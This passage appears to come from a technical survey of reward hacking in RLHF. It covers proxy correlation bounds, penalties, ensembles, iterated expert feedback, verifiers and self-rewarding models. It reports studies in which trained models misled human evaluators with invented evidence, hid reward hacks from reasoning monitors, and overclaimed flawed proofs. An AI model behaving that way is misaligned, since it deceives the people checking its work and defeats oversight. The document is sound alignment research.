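A proxy that measures the starting policy's behavior well can become a bad measure as training changes that behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for proxies that correlate positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior (r > 0). Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than it had at the start. In ordinary driving, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, but this correlation breaks down once a policy learns to block the on-ramp.

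Their main theorem gives a minimum for the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's behavior, of the new probability divided by the old one, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If the policy moves on until the proxy gain is 1.2 and χ² is 4, the guaranteed gain is 1.25 × (1.2 − 1.2) = 0. The proxy has gone up, and the guarantee has disappeared.

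χ² grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favors things it used to do very rarely. A policy that narrows to half of its former answers has a χ² of 1. If it narrows to a thousandth of them, χ² is 999, although the KL divergence is only ten times as high. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, χ² is about 100 at both thresholds, so moving to rarer answers no longer makes the exploit cheaper.

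Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the usual KL penalty, which compares the policies' actions in each state, with one that compares how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action. They do this because small changes in action can lead to very different states over a long task. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar action by action, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

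The table shows the median true reward across five runs after training on the proxy. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
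| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than it started. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage but brought almost no improvement on the pandemic task and none on the insulin task. The χ² penalty improved on the starting policy on every task, but for the chatbot its advantage over KL was only 0.13, less than the variation between the KL runs. The chatbot's "true" reward came from a second reward model, and the researchers did not train on it directly because they had found that it could also be hacked.

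These figures overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it requires the true reward. The theorem gives a recommended strength based on r, but estimating r also requires some true scores.

### Early stopping and ensembles

The simplest protection is to stop training near the peak. In the run with the small judge, that would have avoided a loss of 0.052 points of true score. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no benefit beyond early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Still, much of the chatbot's gap between 9.16 and 16.81 may have arisen because the run without a penalty had no stopping point.

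The proxy keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who wants to stop there needs another way to find it. One way is to have experts mark a sample of the policy's latest answers and calculate the judge's current J. With 100 good and 100 bad answers, the margin of error is roughly 0.11, which is precise enough to detect a fall from 0.58 to 0.28 but not to pinpoint when J reaches zero. As the policy improves, experts also have to mark more answers to find 100 bad ones.

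A developer can also try to make the proxy harder to exploit by training an ensemble of reward models and combining their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining them. Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 3, 3 and 3, and an exploit 2, 2 and 8. Averaging the scores favors the exploit, 4 to 3, while taking the lowest score favors the honest answer, 3 to 2.

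| Rule | Honest answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 2 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3 | 0 |

The mean still ranks the exploit above the honest answer, because one model's large overestimate can outweigh two nearly correct scores. The other two rules rank the honest answer higher. Taking the lowest score prevents over-optimization as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

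If all three reward models give the exploit an 8, every rule for combining their scores favors it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that this happens with real reward models trained on human preferences. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, but several hacks survived because the models made the same mistake. Reward models that start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their final training all miss whatever that pretrained model fails to represent. Their disagreement reflects only the uncertainty from having too few comparisons.

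*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both results. If the reward models are unbiased, the true reward of a policy trained on n of them approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n, so four times as many models halve the bound on the shortfall. If the models share a flaw, they converge on the flawed preference, and adding more doesn't remove it.

Ensembles also take more memory and compute, since every answer needs several scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model to reduce this overhead.

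Of these methods, the χ² penalty produced the largest measured gains over the starting policy, but mostly on simulated control tasks. For language models, it improved only slightly on a well-chosen KL penalty. A developer with some spare expert labels would probably gain more by using them to choose when to stop training than by changing the form of the penalty.

### When people are the part that fails

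All of these experiments assume that the true reward can be measured, which on open-ended tasks usually means asking people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at checking its output in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

The researchers chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained the model with PPO on one of two reward models, the first learned from human judgments of such arguments and the second from general chatbot preferences. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people check programs with two or three simple tests.

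People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who evaluated programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned bonuses for correct judgments. The false positive rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training signal | Rise in approval, in points | False positive rate | Share of judgments that were wrong |
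|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing.

Carelessness among the evaluators doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of them became less accurate, depending on the task and the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' answers became more correct and their wrong answers misled people far less, so the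 cause is probably the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, a wrong argument often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, it was consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence that seemed to fit. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One program that did so passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

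An automatic detector didn't help either. It had recognized planted faults almost perfectly in earlier work but did little better than chance on these answers.

The models were small by late-2026 standards, and the time limits were strict. Experts with a full day might have caught most of the errors. But few developers can pay for a day per answer, and most preference data consist of brief judgments like these. If a developer tracks only approval, the policy appears to improve throughout. Collecting more quick judgments from the same kind of evaluator would not reveal the problem, because the policy has learned to produce answers that these evaluators misjudge.

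A training signal can also change what a model says without improving what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% rarer, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

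## Renewing the signal with fresh expert feedback

A judge trained on the starting policy's answers becomes less reliable as training changes those answers. When the true reward begins to fall, a developer can pause training, ask experts to judge the policy's latest answers, update the judge, and continue. Christiano and colleagues ran a loop like this in 2017, and of the changes they tried, collecting all the comparisons at the start hurt performance most. For language models, it is still unclear how many expert judgments each round needs and how many rounds keep helping.

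### Why fresh judgments are worth more

In the earlier example of a judge that overrates convincing mistakes, such mistakes made up 2% of the starting policy's answers. If experts mark 1,000 of those answers, they see about 20 convincing mistakes, and marking another 1,000 adds only about 20 more. By the time J has fallen to zero, convincing mistakes make up 17% of the policy's answers, so experts who mark 1,000 new answers see about 170. Most of the old judgments are of plainly bad answers, which the policy has almost stopped giving.

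*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to Anthropic's early chat models. The researchers had found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where the models had few examples to learn from. For about five weeks, they trained new reward models and policies roughly every week, and crowdworkers chose between the latest policies' replies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so the researchers put several versions online at once.

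They also tested whether fresh data helped when the amount of data stayed the same. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's replies, and another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among the starting model, best-of-n selection and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Fresh comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched 74% of choices between the starting model's replies, but only 67% of those between the weekly policies' replies.

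*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared three update schedules for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Offline training collected every comparison from the starting policy. Periodic training retrained the reward model and policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and online training updated both after every 64. Periodic and online training both beat offline training, and the researchers note that periodic training helps more when the periods are shorter.

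The best version of Asghari and colleagues' method matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. Fresh feedback accounts for only part of that reduction, because this version also chose which answers to compare. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt and picked the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this requires extrapolating the offline results to 5,000 times as much data as they used. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the preferences in both training and the final test.

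Frequent updates can make training unstable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In their method, the training signal for an answer is the predicted chance that it beats another answer, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse without requiring a lower learning rate.

### How many rounds keep helping

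Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a larger reward model, used in place of people, compared responses to 1,000 prompts. For most methods, the gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

Reward models trained on all the comparisons so far worked best. But later rounds also did much better than the first when the reward model was trained on only the newest comparisons, which gave it no more data than in the first round. The first round's policy had a negative gold reward once its KL divergence passed about 200, while the gold rewards of later policies stayed positive. This is good evidence that fresh judgments help even when their number stays the same.

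Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the policy from the original model in every round. This discards the previous round's progress but removes any bad behavior the policy has learned. When they continued from the latest policy instead, the policy could not recover from over-optimization, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

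Because the models were small, the results from three rounds are weak evidence about larger systems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat product that kept improving for longer. People preferred new versions to their immediate predecessors only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, but the small gains added up. Between versions 3 and 7, the product's win rate against GPT-4o in human comparisons rose from 37.4% to 46.2%. The reward model consistently overstated the gains between successive versions, predicting that people would prefer the new one 53.6% to 57.6% of the time.

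### Stories and experiment plans

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested the loop on two tasks that have no formula for success. An expert can judge a single answer to either task, but not the tens of thousands that a training run produces. A stronger language model took the expert's place. It wrote a detailed critique of each answer, then scored the answer from 0 to 100.

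| | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, also used as the judge | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in for the expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a suggested topic | Write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on an AI alignment proposal |
| Training prompts | 500 | about 300 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |

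The last row gives the ceiling, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments to reach. Ye and Benton report results as the performance gap recovered, the measure from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but they measure the gap from the untrained policy's score instead of the weak teacher's, so training with a weak judge can already recover part of it. When the weak judge had the expert's grading instructions and no other help, training recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Even these results relied on the expert, because the expert's scores were used to decide when to stop training.

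### Changing the judge's prompt

The cheaper of the two procedures leaves the judge's parameters alone and rewrites its instructions.

1. Sample answers from the current policy and have the expert critique and score them.
2. Give the expert model ten of these answers, with its own gradings and the judge's, and have it write a rubric that would bring the judge's scores closer to its own. Produce 20 rubrics for stories or 10 for plans.
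3. Test each rubric on 800 stories or 960 plans that the expert has scored. Combine the three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's.
4. Train the policy for 50 steps, averaging several gradings of each answer to reduce noise.
5. Have the expert score 100 new answers. If the average has not clearly fallen, return to step 4. Otherwise, return to step 1.

For stories, four rounds recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgments, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. For plans, three rounds recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer judgments than direct training. The weak judge without a rubric recovered 39% on plans, so the rubrics gave no improvement for Haiku.

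In both settings, nearly all the improvement came before the second rubric update. Later rubrics often gave almost every story a high score, which left the policy little to learn from. Ye and Benton suspect that once a policy has optimized against a judge, changing the judge's prompt can no longer correct its scores.

They also tried putting complete expert gradings into the judge's prompt as examples. With some of these prompts, the judge's grades agreed well with the expert's at first, but the policy over-optimized against them faster than against rubrics. The exception was a version with separate examples for each story topic, which recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 expert judgments but did not help with plans.

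Baig and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models examples of researchers' preferences between proposals. The examples helped some models but not others, and the models' explanations often relied on shallow patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Ye and Benton also tried two ways of selecting examples, but neither beat random selection. One picked the answers on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, and the other picked those on which the judge disagreed most with the expert. Asghari and colleagues may have gained from careful selection because they trained a reward model on thousands of comparisons, whereas a prompt has room for only five or ten examples.

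### Fine-tuning the judge on written feedback

The second procedure changes the judge's parameters.

1. Collect the expert's critiques and scores for the starting policy's answers, and fine-tune the judge to reproduce them in full.
2. Train the policy against this judge for a fixed number of steps.
3. Sample new answers from the current policy, collect new expert gradings, and fine-tune the judge on them.
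4. Continue training the policy with the updated judge, and repeat from step 3 at the next interval.

Fine-tuning Qwen on a small number of gradings lowered its agreement with the expert, and agreement improved only with more gradings, so the first batch has to be large. The table shows the numbers of gradings that Ye and Benton tested.

| Setting | First batch | Each later batch | Training steps between batches | Gap recovered |
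|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, full recovery took only 3 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, while recovering about 80% took up to 20 times fewer. For plans, full recovery took 10 times fewer. The story runs that used fewer judgments fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton think better settings might prevent this. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods mean little.

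To see what the later batches contributed, they trained policies from scratch against the judge from each round. Near the starting policy, all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well, but after several hundred training steps, the later judges agreed with the expert more. Training against the second-round or third-round judge recovered the full gap, while training against the first judge, which had seen only the starting policy's answers, did not. The later judges had also learned from more gradings in total, so this test does not isolate the effect of freshness as cleanly as the one by Wolf and colleagues. It does show that testing judges on the starting policy's answers can fail to reveal which ones will stay accurate as the policy trains.

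### Why scores without reasons failed sooner

Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in the heavy story setting. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update sharply improved the judge's agreement with the expert on the current answers, but agreement soon fell again.

A score of 62 does not show whether a story lost points for its ending or its clichés. A judge given only scores can therefore fit them using any feature that happens to correlate with quality in the current batch, and the policy can then exploit that feature. A critique specifies the faults, so the judge is less likely to rely on a coincidental feature.

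This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. The judge that learned from full gradings wrote a critique before scoring each story, while the other judge produced a number directly. Some of the difference may therefore come from writing the critique rather than from the richer feedback. Testing a judge that writes critiques but learns only from scores would separate the two effects.

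In another version, the judge saw the expert's critique and used it to write its own grading. Ye and Benton removed gradings that mentioned the critique, then fine-tuned the judge on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the story gap, whether or not the judge also saw the expert's score. Human experts might therefore only need to write comments, which many would find easier than using a 100-point scale consistently.

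### Predicting whether a judge will help

A developer would like to know whether a judge is good enough before spending compute on training. Ye and Benton estimate this from how well the judge's advantages match the expert's. Suppose a small update changes each answer's probability in proportion to the judge's advantage:

Δπ(y | x) ≈ η × π(y | x) × A_judge(x, y)

Multiplying by the expert's score and adding up over all answers gives the change in the expert's average score:

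Δ(expert score) ≈ η × average of (A_expert × A_judge)

The expert's advantage can replace the score here because the judge's advantages average zero for each prompt. If the two sets of advantages correlate positively, a small enough update should improve the policy. The advantage correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, calculated for each prompt and then averaged over prompts.

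Suppose the expert gives four stories on one topic 60, 50, 40 and 30, and the judge gives them 7, 8, 6 and 5. The expert's advantages before scaling are 15, 5, −5 and −15, and the judge's are 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The correlation between the two sets of advantages is 0.8, even though the judge reversed the order of the best two stories. When answers are either right or wrong, the correlation for a prompt has the same sign as J.

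It is important to compare stories within each topic because GRPO only uses the judge's comparisons between stories on the same topic. A judge could match the expert on which topics tend to produce good stories but be unable to rank stories on the same topic. Correlating raw scores across topics would make such a judge look useful.

The advantage correlation helped Ye and Benton choose between judges made in the same way. Rubrics with a higher initial correlation usually led to better policies. The correlation was less useful for comparing different kinds of judge, because prompts with examples could start with a high correlation and still fail quickly. In later rounds of rubric training, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was positive.

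The researchers also predicted the change in the expert's score at each training step and added up the predictions. These overwhelmingly pointed to improvement, even while the actual score was falling. At one step where the score dropped sharply, the predicted drop was much smaller. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, cause the mismatch. An average over current answers gives little weight to a fault that appears in one story in a thousand, but training can make that fault common if the judge rewards it.

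### The cost of checking for decline

Measuring the correlation with little noise takes about 1,000 expert judgments. In the prompting procedure, choosing between rubrics and checking for decline used most of the expert budget, and writing a rubric took only ten gradings. Checking every 50 steps with 100 judgments per check requires 1,000 judgments over a run of 500 steps.

The checks can't be much smaller. If story scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 stories has a standard error of 1 point. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a real fall of 1 point would be easy to miss. Less frequent checks require fewer judgments but risk finding the decline too late. Ye and Benton found that an over-optimized policy is hard to repair, as did Wolf and colleagues.

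Grading by human experts would take far longer. Researchers in the TASTE project had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or 10 minutes per proposal. At that rate, one check of 100 experiment plans would take about 17 hours. The first batch of 3,000 gradings for the lightest fine-tuning run would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. The fine-tuning procedure updates the judge on a schedule, which avoids regular checks but requires the larger batches.

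Some warning signs require no extra expert time. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained the policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a similar warning from two reward models trained on different traffic. For version 12, the win rate measured by the model trained on user traffic rose above 70%, the two models' results diverged sharply, and actual user engagement fell. Like ensembles, such comparisons miss errors that the reward models share.

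### What a model in place of experts leaves untested

In Ye and Benton's experiments, the same Opus models supplied the feedback, set the ceiling and scored the final answers. A method therefore recovers 100% of the gap if its answers get the same Opus scores as those of a policy trained directly on Opus's scores. If that policy learned to exploit flaws in Opus's scoring, those exploits are part of the ceiling, and a method that reproduces them counts as a success.

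This is a particular concern for the experiment plans, because when Baig and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on choosing between AI safety proposals, its agreement with experienced researchers was indistinguishable from chance. That result gives little reason to assume that an 18-point gain on Opus 4.5's scale would impress a human researcher. It doesn't show that Opus 4.5 grades plans badly, since writing a good first experiment is a different task from proposing a project.

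A single model is also more consistent than a group of experts. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements among researchers in the TASTE project to different expectations about what would work, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to one person misreading the text. Discussion can correct a misreading, but a judge that learns from several experts' critiques may receive conflicting advice on the same plan.

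Human critiques would probably also be shorter and less uniform than the ones Opus wrote. Fine-tuning might then need more of them, which could shrink the savings factors of 3 to 20. Testing whether the policies improved by human standards would take much less work than repeating the training with human feedback. Experts could compare answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, as Meta's researchers did with sections of their own papers.

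## Training the judge together with the model

Fresh expert feedback can keep a judge accurate as the policy changes, but experts have to supply it in every round. Some developers instead try to improve the judge during training with little further help from people. This approach assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Where that is true, a judge that keeps learning can stay accurate as the policy improves.

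### When checking is easier than producing

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route through 20 points takes 20 look-ups, while finding a valid one could require searching about 60 quadrillion routes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this task to show that a model can learn to recognize valid routes without learning to produce them.

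The advantage can reverse when a task has many correct answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of naming two networks with different structures. This is easy to do by choosing networks with different numbers of connections, but deciding whether two given networks differ can be hard. Factual questions may offer no advantage, because a model that doesn't know a treaty's date will struggle to recognize it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test that found no advantage on factual questions with a Qwen-2 model, but the paper argues that facts in general do show one.

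The gap also depends on the model. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measure it as

gap = average quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own − average quality of a single answer

If a model's stories average 50 points and the ones it picks from groups of eight average 56, the gap is 6 points. A model that picks at random has a gap of zero. Training on the model's own picks shrinks the gap, because the model increasingly writes the kind of answer it would have picked. Once the gap has closed, further progress requires a better judge.

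### A verifier for proofs

Models trained only on final answers are poor judges of proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a November 2025 DeepSeek paper by Shao, Luo and colleagues, reports that they often accept proofs with obvious flaws. The researchers therefore had to create the gap by training a verifier.

They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a language model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.

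The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then score it. Provided that its output had the right format, its reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

With this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 earns full reward even if the fault it describes isn't real. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second check, which they call meta-verification. They had experts score the verifier's written analyses, then trained a second model on those scores to judge whether the faults were real and justified the verdict. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score, so a correct verdict based on a nonexistent fault can earn nothing.

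With the second check, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The same model supplied the new reward and measured the improvement, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what that model scores highly.

The researchers then used the verifier's score to train a policy to write proofs. They found that a policy asked to prove a statement and assess its own proof tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

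R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment earns points for matching the verifier's score and for naming real faults. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the policy correctly explains what is wrong with it, and 0 if the policy calls it correct. The policy earns the most by finding and fixing its errors before it answers.

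Each round trained the verifier first and then started the policy from the verifier's parameters. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the skills of the verifier and the policy. The two therefore shared much of their training.

### Labeling new proofs by repeated checking

As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed labeled examples of them. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling with this rule:

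1. Generate n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, run the second check m times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, give the proof that score. If no analysis reports a valid fault, give it a 1. Otherwise, discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2.

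| Proof | Scores from the eight analyses | Analyses confirmed by the second check | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 twice, 0.5 once, 1 five times | Both zeros | 0 |
| B | 0 once, 1 seven times | None | 1 |
| C | 0 once, 1 seven times | The zero | None, so discard it or ask an expert |

Repetition helps because a single analysis can miss a subtle flaw. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding it, all eight miss it 17% of the time, and the flawed proof gets a score of 1. With 32 analyses, the chance that they all miss it falls below 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the analyses fail independently. As with majority votes, repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier never recognizes.

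In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgment in quality checks, but give no agreement rate.

Experts also scored the final proofs, so the contest results are stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analyzed each 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It also solved four of six problems from China's 2024 national olympiad and got partial credit on another.

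Its IMO score of 83.3% equals the 35 out of 42 points that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had achieved that year. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points on that year's problems (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

The contest scores show that the whole procedure works, but not how much the improving verifier contributed, because *DeepSeekMath-V2* does not include a comparison with a policy trained with only the first verifier.

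### What a verifier learns from its labels

A verifier can match expert labels without following the mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) reports a crude rule that was right 65% of the time on one public set of labeled proofs, beating GPT-4.1. The rule accepted a proof only if it contained a row of three dashes and its problem didn't mention a triangle. Models often fail at geometry, and the strongest models in the set happened to separate sections with dashes.

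The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier on this set. On separate proofs from recent contests, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On an equal mix of right and wrong solutions to problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the variation between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the verifier had mostly become stricter and better at spotting poor style, such as missing justifications. A policy trained against such a verifier could learn to write proofs that merely look rigorous.

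Getting better at solving problems also doesn't reliably make a policy better at checking solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained some models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge their own solutions. The table shows how often the models correctly judged another model's solutions, and their average accuracy when solving problems from six benchmarks.

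| Model | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training models to judge answers made them about as good at solving problems as direct training did, and the largest model then needed only a quarter as many tokens per answer. Training on solving improved judging only in the largest model. These results support training a judge and policy together, but the correct verdicts came from answer keys, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can teach itself to judge where no key exists.

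Proof verification was still far from solved in October 2026. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states that it relies mainly on expert inspection.

### Models that reward themselves

The simplest way to train a judge and policy together is to use one model for both. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example evaluations. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5. It then trained with DPO on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

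The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over three versions. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement in judging came earlier, when the example evaluations, which had been filtered to match human rankings, raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which may have contributed to the higher win rates. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in practice.

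*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to prevent this by having the model also compare pairs of its own judgments and train on the ones it preferred. Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the training in judging.

But the extra check soon became biased toward higher scores. When comparing two judgments, the model initially chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time, and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last. The second check in *DeepSeekMath-V2* had a similar role, but experts had labeled its training data.

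In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage self-judging adds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own pass-or-fail verdicts about safety and treated GPT-5's verdicts as the true reward. At the start, the two models' verdicts matched on 84.8% of Llama's answers, and three rounds of training raised the share of good answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. When the researchers reversed enough correct verdicts to lower the initial agreement to 72.1%, the share fell by 13.3 points.

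They then compared this run with one that had the same first update but used a frozen copy of the judge. By the third round, the share of good answers had fallen by a further 12.8 points with self-judging, but by only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. The bad labels did little harm at first, and nearly all of the decline came after the model began judging with its updated parameters.

Agreement of 84.8% is not a safe threshold for other tasks. Even a judge that passed everything would have agreed with GPT-5 on about 90% of the initial answers. Zhu and colleagues also found that the point at which training starts to do harm varies with the model and task.

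*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports a milder version of this drift. Training a policy and reward in one shared set of added parameters temporarily improved results on problems like those used in training, but the gains did not carry over to a second benchmark. Each setting was run only once, so small score differences may be due to chance.

These results are consistent with the earlier evidence that frozen judges fail. Retraining a judge on expert feedback gives it information about errors it had missed. When a judge is retrained on its own verdicts, it gets no such information, and the update can strengthen its existing mistakes.

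### Outside checks on shared mistakes

The main risk of training a judge and policy together is that they come to make the same mistakes. The judge approves a faulty answer from the policy, and the next judge is trained on that verdict. The reward keeps rising and the verdicts look consistent, so nothing inside the loop reveals the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes such a collapse into shared shortcuts and concludes that the loop needs outside preference data or a judge trained to find the policy's weaknesses.

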